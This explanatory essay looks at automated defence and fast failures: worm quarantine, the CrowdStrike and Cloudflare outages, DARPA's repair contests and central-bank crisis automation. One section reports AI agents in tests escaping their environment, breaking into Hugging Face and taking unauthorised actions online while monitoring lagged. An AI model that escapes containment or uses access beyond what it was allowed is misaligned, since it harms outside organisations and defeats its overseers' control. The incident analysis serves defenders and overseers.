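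Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which trained programs keep a simulated grid working by switching lines and changing the output of power stations. Grid operators have tested similar programs as advisers, which propose actions for a person to accept or reject. Advice suits problems such as an overloaded line, where the operator may have several minutes to respond. In a cascade like the one in Spain, an operator could not read the advice in time. A program allowed to act alone would need an independent monitor like the one Sha proposed for aircraft.

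Learned software can also affect the grid from outside the control room. Owners of batteries and solar plants use it to forecast prices and decide when to sell, and inverters can carry out those decisions within seconds. Red Eléctrica complained that solar plants already changed their output abruptly when market prices moved, which disturbed the voltage before other controls could react. Owners who used similar models could all act at once, as trading firms could. Grid operators can limit this in advance by capping how fast a plant may change its output, and the Iberian investigation recommended tighter rules of that kind.

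## Automated defence against cyberattacks

The attackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had been inside the electricity companies' networks for months. Anyone who found them in that time could have shut them out before they cut the power. Other attacks reach most of their targets within minutes. People can therefore carry out some parts of a network's defence but not others.

People have investigated intrusions and repaired the damage for as long as there have been networks. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, found a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. He spent most of the next year tracing it to an intruder in West Germany, largely by printing out what the intruder typed and reading it. Investigators now have software to search their records, but the job is still much the same.

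Nobody has ever screened all of a large network's traffic by hand, because there is too much of it, as with the imagined filter that needed 3.5 million staff. Mail providers automatically check every message, and antivirus software checks programs before they run. Many of these filters use machine learning, and spam filters were among the first such systems that the public used every day. People have also never blocked an attack by hand while it spread from machine to machine within seconds, because they can't react fast enough.

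### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody's help. The Slammer worm began to spread among computers running Microsoft's database software shortly before 5:30 a.m. UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected machines and think the true number was higher.

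The technical report *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) says the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, the worm would spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or some 2.3 minutes. It took longer because it kept up this pace for only about the first 40 seconds, after which its copies competed for network capacity, according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. It still infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

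Administrators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites had set their routers and firewalls to block the worm's traffic. The traffic was unusually easy to block because it was distinctive and used a channel that few important services needed. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

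Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion it caused was enough to cancel flights, shut down cash machines and disable the terminals that emergency call-takers used in Bellevue, Washington. The congestion also made the worm obvious. If it had gone quiet after ten minutes, the researchers think it would have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and many owners might never have learned that their machines were infected. They would have been in the same position as Wiener's supervisor, who learns too late that it was time to use the switch.

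### How fast a quarantine has to be

The researchers proposed automatic containment, which stops infected machines from reaching healthy ones. It does not require anyone to understand the worm or repair the flaw, so a machine might do it quickly. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated how quickly, starting from the Code Red worm of July 2001, which infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours.

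They borrowed a standard model of epidemics. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, it grows at the rate

di/dt = β·i·(1 − i)

where β is the rate at which one infected machine finds new victims while nearly all the others are still healthy. A worm that tries *r* addresses a second at random, in a network with *N* vulnerable machines and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) addresses, has

β = r·N / 2^32

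With 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 attempts a second, each infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. The number of infected machines in the model therefore doubles about every 14 minutes. The Slammer researchers later gave a doubling time of 37 minutes for the real Code Red, so the model overestimates how fast the worm spread.

The simulated defences worked in two ways. Under address blacklisting, every machine refuses traffic from any address the system has identified as infected. Under content filtering, every machine refuses any traffic containing the worm's recognisable pattern. The *reaction time* is the time taken to detect the infection, notify every machine and start blocking traffic.

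Blacklisting contained the simulated worm if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. An infected machine needed that long, on average, to find a victim, so a faster reaction typically blocked it before it could infect another. With a slower reaction, each machine infected more than one other on average before it was blocked, and the epidemic kept growing. Content filtering could take up to two hours to react, because the worm's pattern could be identified from one infected machine and a single filter then blocked traffic from all the rest.

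Defences have less time to react to faster worms. Against a worm making 100 attempts a second, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes and filtering within 18. (The paper says in one place that this limits infection to 10 per cent and in another to 1 per cent.) Against a worm making 1,000 attempts a second, filtering had to react within 2 minutes.

By the same equation, Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that each infected machine found a new victim about every 12 seconds, so blacklisting would have needed to react within that time. A perfect filter would have had about 80 seconds before the worm infected 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines. Even that figure is for an average outbreak. Moore and colleagues designed for the worst 5 per cent of outbreaks, which leave less time because the worm happens to find vulnerable machines faster at the start.

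These reaction times also assume that the system covers every machine on the internet. With filters at the edges of half of all customer networks (more than 5,000), the simulated system could not limit even Code Red to 10 per cent of vulnerable machines, however fast it reacted. Filters in the 100 largest networks worked much better because those networks were on 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks. Even so, a worm making 100 attempts a second infected at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day.

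Even a small gap matters because a worm can still spread through it exponentially. If 1 per cent of routes remain open and infected machines find victims at 1 per cent of the former rate, a worm that doubled every 83 seconds will double every 2.3 hours. In a day it will double ten times, producing more than a thousand infected machines for each one infected at the start.

The paper also considers slowing the worm. A researcher at Hewlett-Packard had proposed that each computer limit how often it contacts machines it has not contacted before. Ordinary users would seldom notice, and if every computer did it, worms might spread up to ten times more slowly. Slammer would then have doubled every 85 seconds and needed at least 23 minutes to reach 75,000 machines. A person could notice something in that time but probably could not organise the internet's largest networks, so the paper concludes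 that detection and filtering had to be automatic.

### A defence that spread faster than Slammer

By 2024 many companies had a private version of such a system. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, sold a program called Falcon that ran deep inside Windows, where it could stop malicious software before it did damage. The firm wrote new detection rules as it learned of new threats and sent them to customers' machines automatically.

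At 4:09 a.m. UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software a rule that crashed Windows. The company's root cause analysis, published that August, traces the fault to a type of rule introduced in February. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new rule required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's software for checking rules before release missed the problem because it was written as if there would be 21 values. Falcon uses machine learning for some of its work, but this fault was in ordinary code.

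CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rule after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, less than 1 per cent of the total. That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, more than Slammer is known to have infected altogether.

Most of the machines crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Some managed to download it after as many as 15 restarts. For the rest, somebody had to start the machine in a special recovery mode and delete one file. Many companies had encrypted their disks, so the person also needed a long recovery key for each encrypted machine.

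Any technician can delete a file, but doing so on 8.5 million machines was difficult. If each machine took 15 minutes, the work would require more than 2 million hours, or about 1,060 people working for a year. It went faster because the machines' owners could all work at once. CrowdStrike said that about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were running again by July 29. By then, Delta Air Lines had cancelled about 7,000 flights.

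The obvious precaution is to send each rule to a small group of machines first and continue only if they keep running. CrowdStrike afterwards adopted this, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and gave customers settings to delay updates. If it had sent the faulty rule to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed.

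But an hour is too long if the rule is meant to stop something like Slammer. A company that releases every rule slowly will sometimes be late, but releasing every rule immediately risks doing more damage than the attack. CrowdStrike's rule was meant to gather information about possible new attack methods, which could easily have waited an hour. A sensible policy would keep instant release for emergencies, which people would define in advance. The emergency rules would then be the least tested, and a mistake in one would reach every machine.

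### Machines that repair software

A filter only keeps an attack away from a flaw, and somebody still has to repair the flaw. People have always made these repairs, though slowly. The military research agency DARPA has run two contests to find out whether machines could make them alone.

The first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, held its final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computers each defended a set of programs they had never seen before, while looking for flaws in the same programs on their rivals' machines. The programs were written for the contest and ran on a simplified operating system. To install a repaired program, a computer had to take the service offline for one round, and it lost points for doing so. Repairing a flaw that nobody was attacking could therefore leave it worse off. Mayhem, a system built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.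 Later that week it entered a hacking contest against human teams and came last.

The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real software, including programs that hospitals and infrastructure companies depend on. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *SoK*. Forty-two teams took part in the semifinal and seven reached the final, where their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each system had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for large language models. The organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not simply reproduce memorised answers.

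A system earned 1 or 2 points for proving that a flaw existed and 3 to 6 for repairing it without breaking the program. An immediate answer earned twice as much as one submitted at the last minute. The rules were lenient about mistakes, since a system that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only 6 per cent of its score for it. A hospital installing repairs that nobody had reviewed could not be as lenient.

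The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. In the final, they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11. A repair took 45 minutes on average.

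DARPA puts the cost at $152 per task, but a task was not the same as a repaired flaw. If all seven teams had spent their full budgets, the planted flaws would have cost $17,500 each to find. This estimate is deliberately high because several teams often found the same flaw, but it excludes two years of the developers' salaries.

Most teams combined large language models with *fuzzing*, an older technique in which a program runs repeatedly on altered inputs until one makes it fail. The system that came second, from the New York company Trail of Bits, used language models only where traditional tools fell short, and avoided the most powerful models. Before the final, the teams went through three unscored rounds, after which they could correct errors in their systems. Zhang and colleagues credit these rounds with preventing failures in the final, so people had done a good deal to make the 143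 hours of autonomy possible.

Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* compares the 45 minutes with the 491 days that an American official said it takes, on average, to patch a vulnerability in health care, and the 60 to 90 days in other sectors. The comparison makes the automated systems look better than it should, because most of those 491 days presumably pass while hospitals test a patch, wait for a manufacturer to approve it, or find a time when they can switch the equipment off. About six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the worm used. A system that wrote the same patch in 45 minutes would not have protected the 75,000 computers whose owners hadn't installed it.

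Faster repair still helps where nobody has time to look for flaws, as is common with software that volunteers maintain. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important programs, and they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the offer ended in March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The agency tracked how the teams dealt with the programs' maintainers, because a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept a repair. If the systems produce repairs faster than maintainers can read them, the speed of that review limits how quickly flaws are fixed.

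### Days to notice, an hour to stop

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by a user called skybrian, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to the reconstruction, the agents were inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days, including a weekend.

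Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI. A company of its size receives far more security alerts than its staff can read. If it had 1,000 a day and each took ten minutes, reading them all would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the alerts, and a combination of them revealed the break-in. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also had AI agents read the attackers' log, which took hours rather than the usual days.

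Staff first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. They then switched to a model that the company could run on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. This is a sensible form of substitution, because a backup that a company has to choose and install during an attack will probably not be ready in time.

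OpenAI took longer to notice, although the agents were its own. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen some of the same behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff began stopping the test runs after a further alert on July 19, 22 days after the one in June. They connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that this was about a week after the intrusion peaked.

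The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month, in which agents in 10 of its 122 test runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity ran from July 25 to July 28 and the attempts failed. The agents had been active for up to three days when the security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of the research systems on July 28. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

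OpenAI concluded that safeguards must operate at the speed of the agents. That would help, but speed explains only part of what went wrong. The 17,600 recorded actions averaged fewer than three a minute over the whole period. They must have come in bursts that nobody could have followed live, but a person who had looked at the right record on any of those days would have had hours to stop the agents. OpenAI staff did look in June, but they misjudged what they saw.

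Both companies have since tried to shorten the delay before a person acts. A serious alert at Hugging Face now reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI staff will hear of a problem within 30 minutes, and that the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. The automatic pause is the more important change because the work will now stop when people are slow or unsure, whereas in June the tests continued unless somebody decided to stop them.

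### Pulling the plug

The test runs were easy to give up, since the organisations lost little beyond some results by stopping them. Disconnection works well in such cases. It is quick, needs no understanding of the attack, and protects against attacks nobody has seen before.

Disconnecting a working service causes much the same outage that an attacker might have wanted. In May 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company itself shut down the pipeline in case the attack spread to the controls. The pipeline was in a safe state while idle, but the shutdown lasted five days, and thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol, partly because of panic buying.

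A week after that attack began, Ireland's public health service switched off all its computer systems to contain another one. Hospitals had a limited manual mode, in which staff could write on paper and carry results between wards. But they could not easily see patients' earlier scans or records, and they cancelled large numbers of appointments. The service took about four months to restore its systems fully. Disconnecting was probably still the right decision despite the disruption to patients' care, because the attackers were encrypting the data.

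Administrators can also block one kind of traffic and keep the rest, as they did with Slammer. They were lucky that the worm didn't use the channel that carries web pages. Moore and colleagues warn that blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

Disconnecting can also prevent a site from receiving the fix. When the first well-known internet worm infected several thousand machines in November 1988, programmers at Berkeley and MIT analysed it and within about a day worked out how to stop it. They e-mailed instructions, but many sites had disconnected to protect themselves and didn't receive them. A company that plans to disconnect therefore needs another way to reach its suppliers and staff, such as a printed list of telephone numbers.

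### Making speed matter less

Many security engineers would say that the focus on reaction times is misplaced, because a well-built network doesn't need a defender who reacts in seconds. In their view, its owners protect it at human speed, before any attack, by installing patches promptly, dividing the network into segments so that an intruder in one can't reach the others, and keeping backups from which they can rebuild whatever they lose.

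The epidemic model gives this view a good deal of support. The rate β is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so every repair slows the worm's spread to the remaining machines. If owners had repaired 90 per cent of the machines that Slammer infected, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 85, and it would have had only 7,500 machines to infect. With 99 per cent repaired, it would have doubled about every 14 minutes, which leaves people some time to act. Slower defences can also protect against attackers who move slowly. A review by the accountants PwC found that the criminals had been in the Irish health service's network for eight weeks before they struck, and that antivirus software had raised alerts which nobody properly followed up.

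Moore and colleagues were pessimistic about prevention because they expected widespread flaws to persist. They pointed out that owners took sixteen days to fix most of the machines that Code Red infected, and that thousands still had the flaw after six weeks. Owners also can't fix a flaw that nobody has discovered. Network segments may be less separate than their owners believe, as OpenAI learned when agents that were supposed to be offline reached the internet. Backups can restore lost data but can't make stolen data secret again.

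The 2017 cyberattack on the shipping company Maersk shows both the value of backups and how easily they fail. That June, a destructive program called NotPetya spread through Maersk's network within minutes. The company had backups of most individual servers, but not of the directory that listed which users and machines its computers should trust. About 150 servers around the world held copies of the directory and served as one another's backups, and NotPetya wiped all except one at nearly the same time. According to *Wired*, staff eventually found the intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Its chairman said freight volume fell by only 20 per cent during the recovery because employees booked and tracked containers by hand.

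## Automated address and traffic management in cloud networks

Maersk could rebuild its network because one copy of its directory had survived. The internet depends on a far larger directory, which links names such as example.com to the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. People once kept that whole directory by hand in a single file.

Today's directory is the Domain Name System (DNS). When somebody types a name ending in .com into a browser, a program called a resolver looks up the address in stages. It queries a root server, which refers it to the .com servers. Those refer it to the servers that hold the site's own records, which reply with the address. The resolver stores the answer for as long as the site's owner has specified, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for every visitor. The owner of a busy service can list several addresses under one name and change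 them as machines are added or removed.

### One file for the whole network

In *Host Tables, Top Level Domain Names and the Origin of Dot Com*, Feinler (2010) describes how people did this job on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. She ran the information centre in Menlo Park, California, that kept the official list from the early 1970s. When a site connected a new computer, her staff asked for its details, checked that nobody else had taken the name, and added it to the list. Administrators e-mailed later changes to the centre, which issued a new file once or twice a week, according to O'Reilly's *The History of the Domain Name System*. Each site then copied the file. The list was usable, but Goodfellow (2020) recalls in *Before the DNS* that it was frequently out of date.

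*Development of the Domain Name System* (Mockapetris and Dunlap, 1988) explains that the traffic needed to distribute the file grew much faster than the network. If the number of computers doubles, the file is twice as long and twice as many computers need a copy, so each edition takes four times as much traffic. If the centre also has to issue editions twice as often, the total is eight times as much. *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1983) describes the file's size and the frequency of updates as "near the limit of manageability".

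The DNS solved this problem by dividing the list among many people. Each organisation managed its own section, which an administrator typically kept in a text file. The designers left out a way for programs to update the records because they expected people to reject a system that looked too complex. They recommended storing a computer's address for two days, which suited a list that seldom changed.

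The owner of a small website can edit its DNS records by hand, but a large cloud service has too many for this. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a service like its DynamoDB database has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software updates as equipment fails or new capacity becomes available. If 300,000 records each needed two minutes of a person's attention every hour, 10,000 people would be busy at any moment, and it would take a staff of about 42,000 to cover every shift. They would also all have to work from the latest instructions, which Amazon's software failed to do in October 2025.

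### Amazon's empty record

Amazon rents DynamoDB to other companies and uses it in many of its own services. Two kinds of program managed its DNS records, and AWS does not describe either as learning from data. The Planner monitored the load balancers, which spread requests among servers, and regularly produced a plan of which load balancers each DNS name should point to. Three Enactors put the plans into effect. They ran independently in separate locations so that the others could continue if one failed.

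The outage began with a fault in timing between two Enactors, here called A and B (the plan numbers are invented):

1. Enactor A took plan 100, confirmed that it was newer than the plan in use, and began to update the names one by one. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced more plans, and Enactor B quickly applied plan 110 to every name.
3. B began to delete plans much older than 110. At the same moment A, relying on its earlier check, reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced plan 110 with plan 100.
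4. B deleted plan 100 because it was so old. But the main name was now using that plan, so the deletion removed every address from its record.

Engineers call this a *race condition*, because the result depends on which program acts first. The system ran three Enactors in case one broke down, but A and B were both working. Repeating the check before each change would have made the fault less likely, but ruling it out would require the check and the change to happen as a single step.

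The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a later plan and repair the record. From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, programs trying to connect to DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could not find its address. Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS. They then needed temporary fixes to get some of their internal tools working again, and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes, as the empty answers stored by resolvers expired.

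The engineers had repaired the record by hand, but they did not take over the Planner's job of deciding where traffic should go. Amazon then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add safeguards. AWS doesn't explain how it managed the records in the meantime. A DNS record keeps working if nobody changes it, as long as the machines it lists are still there, so Amazon could stop this automation far more safely than a pilot could switch off the X-29's computers. The records would become less suitable as machines failed and demand shifted, but people would usually have some time to act.

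### Twelve more hours

Repairing the record took less than three hours, but the services that depended on DynamoDB took almost 12 more hours to recover. One of them was EC2, which rents out virtual computers. Its management software holds a "lease" on each physical server and checks the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Virtual computers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

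When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew a very large number of leases and could not finish before the attempts timed out. Suppose it can handle 100 requests a second and each expires after five minutes, so that it can handle 30,000 in time. If 60,000 arrive together, half expire and new attempts for those servers join the queue, so the software can stay busy indefinitely while achieving very little.

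Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. They regained control by reducing the load until the software could renew leases again, and it had renewed all of them by 5:28.

Another automatic system then made matters worse by testing new virtual computers before their network settings had reached them. As a result, it sometimes marked working equipment as faulty, took it out of service, and put it back when the next test succeeded. The system also became overloaded. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal of capacity, which returned the working equipment to service. They left this function off for four and a half hours. Amazon later decided to cap how much capacity the system could remove at once.

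A prepared fallback also failed. Amazon's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a program there began returning invalid data about customers' accounts. The site could bypass that program only if it returned no data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. It uses a machine learning system to score every request by how likely it is to come from an automated program, or bot. Website owners can use the scores to keep bots out. Nobody could score the requests by hand, because each score has to be ready before the page loads.

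The model relies on a file that lists which features of a request it should consider. Software produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network. Cloudflare (2025) recounts that on November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions caused this software to list many features more than once. The file normally contained about 60 features, and Cloudflare's machines had reserved memory for 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the program that handles web traffic crashed. The fault was in the ordinary software around the learned model, not in the model itself.

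The cause was hard to find because engineers were changing the database gradually. Every five minutes the database might produce a good file or a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to fail too. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and staff were not confident that the file was responsible until 13:37.

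At 14:24 they stopped the software from producing new files. They put an earlier file into the distribution queue by hand and forced the traffic program to restart. By 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally. People had chosen the file, but the model resumed scoring the requests.

Staff had already reduced the damage at 13:05 by moving two services to an older version of the traffic program. The older version didn't crash on the bad file, but it gave every request a score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many genuine visitors, while those that ignored the scores were unaffected. Cloudflare has since planned to make its software respond to a bad file by using a known good one or letting traffic through without a score. Letting traffic through means doing without the scoring function for a while, and some website owners may prefer to block visitors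 rather than admit bots.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

After the November outage, Cloudflare said it would add more kill switches so that staff could quickly turn off faulty features. Seventeen days later, one of its existing kill switches caused another outage.

On December 5, Cloudflare staff were gradually increasing how much of each request the company's firewall could examine, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and since no customer depended on it, they decided to turn it off. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they followed the standard procedure for a kill switch that had worked in several earlier incidents.

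The testing tool used a rule with the action "execute", which makes the firewall run a second set of rules. Nobody had ever applied the kill switch to a rule of this type. The firewall correctly skipped the rule, but a later step tried to read results that the rule had never produced, so the program failed and visitors received an error page. The mistake had been in the code for years. The failure affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic, until staff reversed the change 25 minutes later.

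Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as a failure caused by a reliability system. Cloudflare's kill switch sent its instruction to every server within seconds, so the failure spread quickly, as it did with CrowdStrike's faulty rule. That speed is useful in an emergency, but this was not one, and staff could have turned off the testing tool on a few servers first.

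They could also have tested the switch more thoroughly. Cloudflare mentions four kinds of action and two versions of the traffic program, which make only eight combinations. Each test would have to continue after the switch had stopped the rule, because the stop worked and the failure came afterwards. Testing several switches together is much harder. Twenty switches have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of on and off, so engineers can't test every situation in which they might need a switch, even if they can test every use of each one separately.

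### Automating a job that staff still did

Cloudflare's next large outage began with an effort to automate a manual task. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. If it withdraws an announcement and nobody else makes one, the traffic can't be delivered. Staff removed blocks from the service by hand when customers asked. Cloudflare considered this risky and wrote a program to do it, as part of its effort to prevent outages like those of 2025.

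In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain that the program was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting removal. It left one value in the request empty, so the database returned every block. The program withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute, before an engineer found it and shut it down.

Stopping the program prevented further damage but did not restore the blocks. Some customers announced theirs again through Cloudflare's control panel, and engineers reversed many of the other withdrawals. About 300 blocks were not restored until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours after the engineer stopped the program. The program had also deleted the settings that linked these blocks to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to send the settings to every machine again.

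People could take this job back because they had been doing it until that day and there were few enough requests to handle by hand. Cloudflare still wants to automate it, but with a circuit breaker that halts changes if they are too fast or too widespread. For example, a limit of 20 withdrawals an hour would have stopped the faulty program in about a minute. Cloudflare has since said that it has finished the work that would have prevented both 2025 outages. This is the company's own assessment, and the February outage showed that such work can introduce new faults.

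### Going back to an earlier version

Returning to an earlier version of a program or file is a form of substitution, and it can be quick. Cloudflare took more than two hours to find out which file to replace, but once it had stopped producing new files, it restored most traffic in six minutes.

Engineers can restore an earlier version only if they have kept it and can install it while other systems are broken. During the November outage, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. The earlier version must also suit current conditions. Going back to old code made Knight Capital's losses worse, and Amazon's outage began when an old plan replaced a newer one.

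Restoring an earlier version of software doesn't help if that version contains the same fault. In November 2026 a failure in Microsoft's gateway servers disrupted e-mail and other services for almost 24 hours. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that undoing recent code changes was not enough, because the defect dated from an update in July and had appeared only under heavy load. As servers failed, automatic systems moved their traffic to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. Engineers had to disconnect the servers in batches, correct the software and restart them. Meanwhile, some British hospital staff kept patient records on paper.

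## Central banks facing crises at machine speed

Engineers can often end an outage by restoring an earlier version of the software, but a banking crisis can't be reversed this way, because nobody can make lenders and depositors return the money they have withdrawn. The withdrawals usually stop only when people believe that somebody will lend the banks as much as they need. Central banks have acted as that lender since the nineteenth century, and their officials have always made the decisions themselves, often by telephoning banks and meeting over a weekend.

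In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue that central bank officials will soon be too slow to respond to financial crises. The paper's argument rests on the expectation that AI in private firms will compress crises that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks use machines too. Jon Danielsson directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann is a researcher at the Bank of Canada, though they do not write on the bank's behalf.

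### Run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann analyse a crisis as a game between banks. After a shock, such as a sudden fall in bond prices, each bank must choose whether to stay or run. A bank that stays keeps its assets and goes on lending, and may buy what others are selling cheaply. A bank that runs sells risky assets and calls in loans. Staying is the right choice unless the shock becomes a crisis, in which case running is better.

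Whether one bank's selling becomes a crisis depends largely on what the other banks do. Each sale lowers prices and weakens the remaining banks, giving them more reason to sell. Economists call this a *strategic complementarity*, meaning that one player's move makes the same move more attractive to the others. The banks see much the same news and prices, and they watch one another and the central bank, but none knows what the others will do until they start.

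A bank that expects other banks to run wants to run first. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Danielsson, 2026), gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse in 2021 left its banks holding shares they needed to sell. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest to sell and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion, respectively.

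People made those choices, so the game can happen without AI. But Danielsson and Uthemann think AI changes it in several ways. Software can sell within seconds of detecting a shock. Banks that buy their systems from the same few suppliers, and train them on similar data, are likely to reach the same conclusion at the same time. Each system can also treat the others' sales as evidence that something is wrong and sell too, without communicating with them. And if a bank expects the central bank to respond too slowly, it has more reason to run at the start.

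### A small version with numbers

The following game is much simpler than Danielsson and Uthemann's, and all its numbers are invented. Ten banks hold the same kind of bond. A bank that stays gains $2 million if there is no crisis and loses $30 million if there is one. A bank that runs loses $6 million either way, because it sells in a hurry. If the probability of a crisis is *q*, staying is worth on average

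2(1 − q) − 30q = 2 − 32q

million dollars. This is worse than losing 6 when *q* is more than 0.25, so a bank will run if it thinks the chance of a crisis is above 25 per cent.

Suppose each bank thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that enough others will run to cause a crisis, unless the central bank lends in time. If the chance of timely lending is *r*, then each bank puts the chance of a crisis at *q* = 0.6(1 − *r*).

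| Situation | Chance of timely lending | Chance of a crisis | Average result of staying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks sell over several days and officials decide | 80% | 12% | −$1.8 million | Stay |
| Banks sell within an hour and officials decide | 10% | 54% | −$15.3 million | Run |
| Banks sell within an hour and lending is automatic | 90% | 6% | +$0.1 million | Stay |

The shock and the central bank's willingness to lend are the same in every row. The banks run in the second row only because they expect the money to arrive too late. They stay if they think the chance of timely lending is above 58 per cent and run if they think it is below. Since all ten banks do the same calculation, they all stay or all run, and the belief that a crisis is likely can be enough to cause one.

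Shared models add a separate danger. Suppose each of ten banks uses software that has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless shock for a serious one and selling, and that four sellers are enough to start a crisis. If the systems make their mistakes independently, four or more banks will sell about 1.3 per cent of the time. If all ten banks use the same model, they will all sell 10 per cent of the time. On average, one bank sells per shock in both cases. But at least one bank sells after 65 per cent of shocks when the systems are independent, whereas no bank sells after 90 per cent of shocks when they share a model. Danielsson and Uthemann predict a similar pattern, in which AI smooths out small shocks and amplifies large ones. A central bank that judged risk by everyday price movements might conclude that AI had made markets safer.

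### How fast the next crisis might be

The game shows what could happen if banks act faster than the central bank, but not how much faster they will be. The evidence on this is mixed. Danielsson says that treasury departments, which manage a bank's cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. But he also said in a December 2025 talk, *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025), that people still make the decisions in many areas of finance, with AI's help. Similarly, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly.

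Bank runs have become faster even without AI. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme two days later. The Federal Reserve already had the power to lend to the bank, but the bank had not arranged enough collateral to borrow quickly. The episode is good evidence that a run can outpace officials, and that preparation may matter as much as the speed of the decision.

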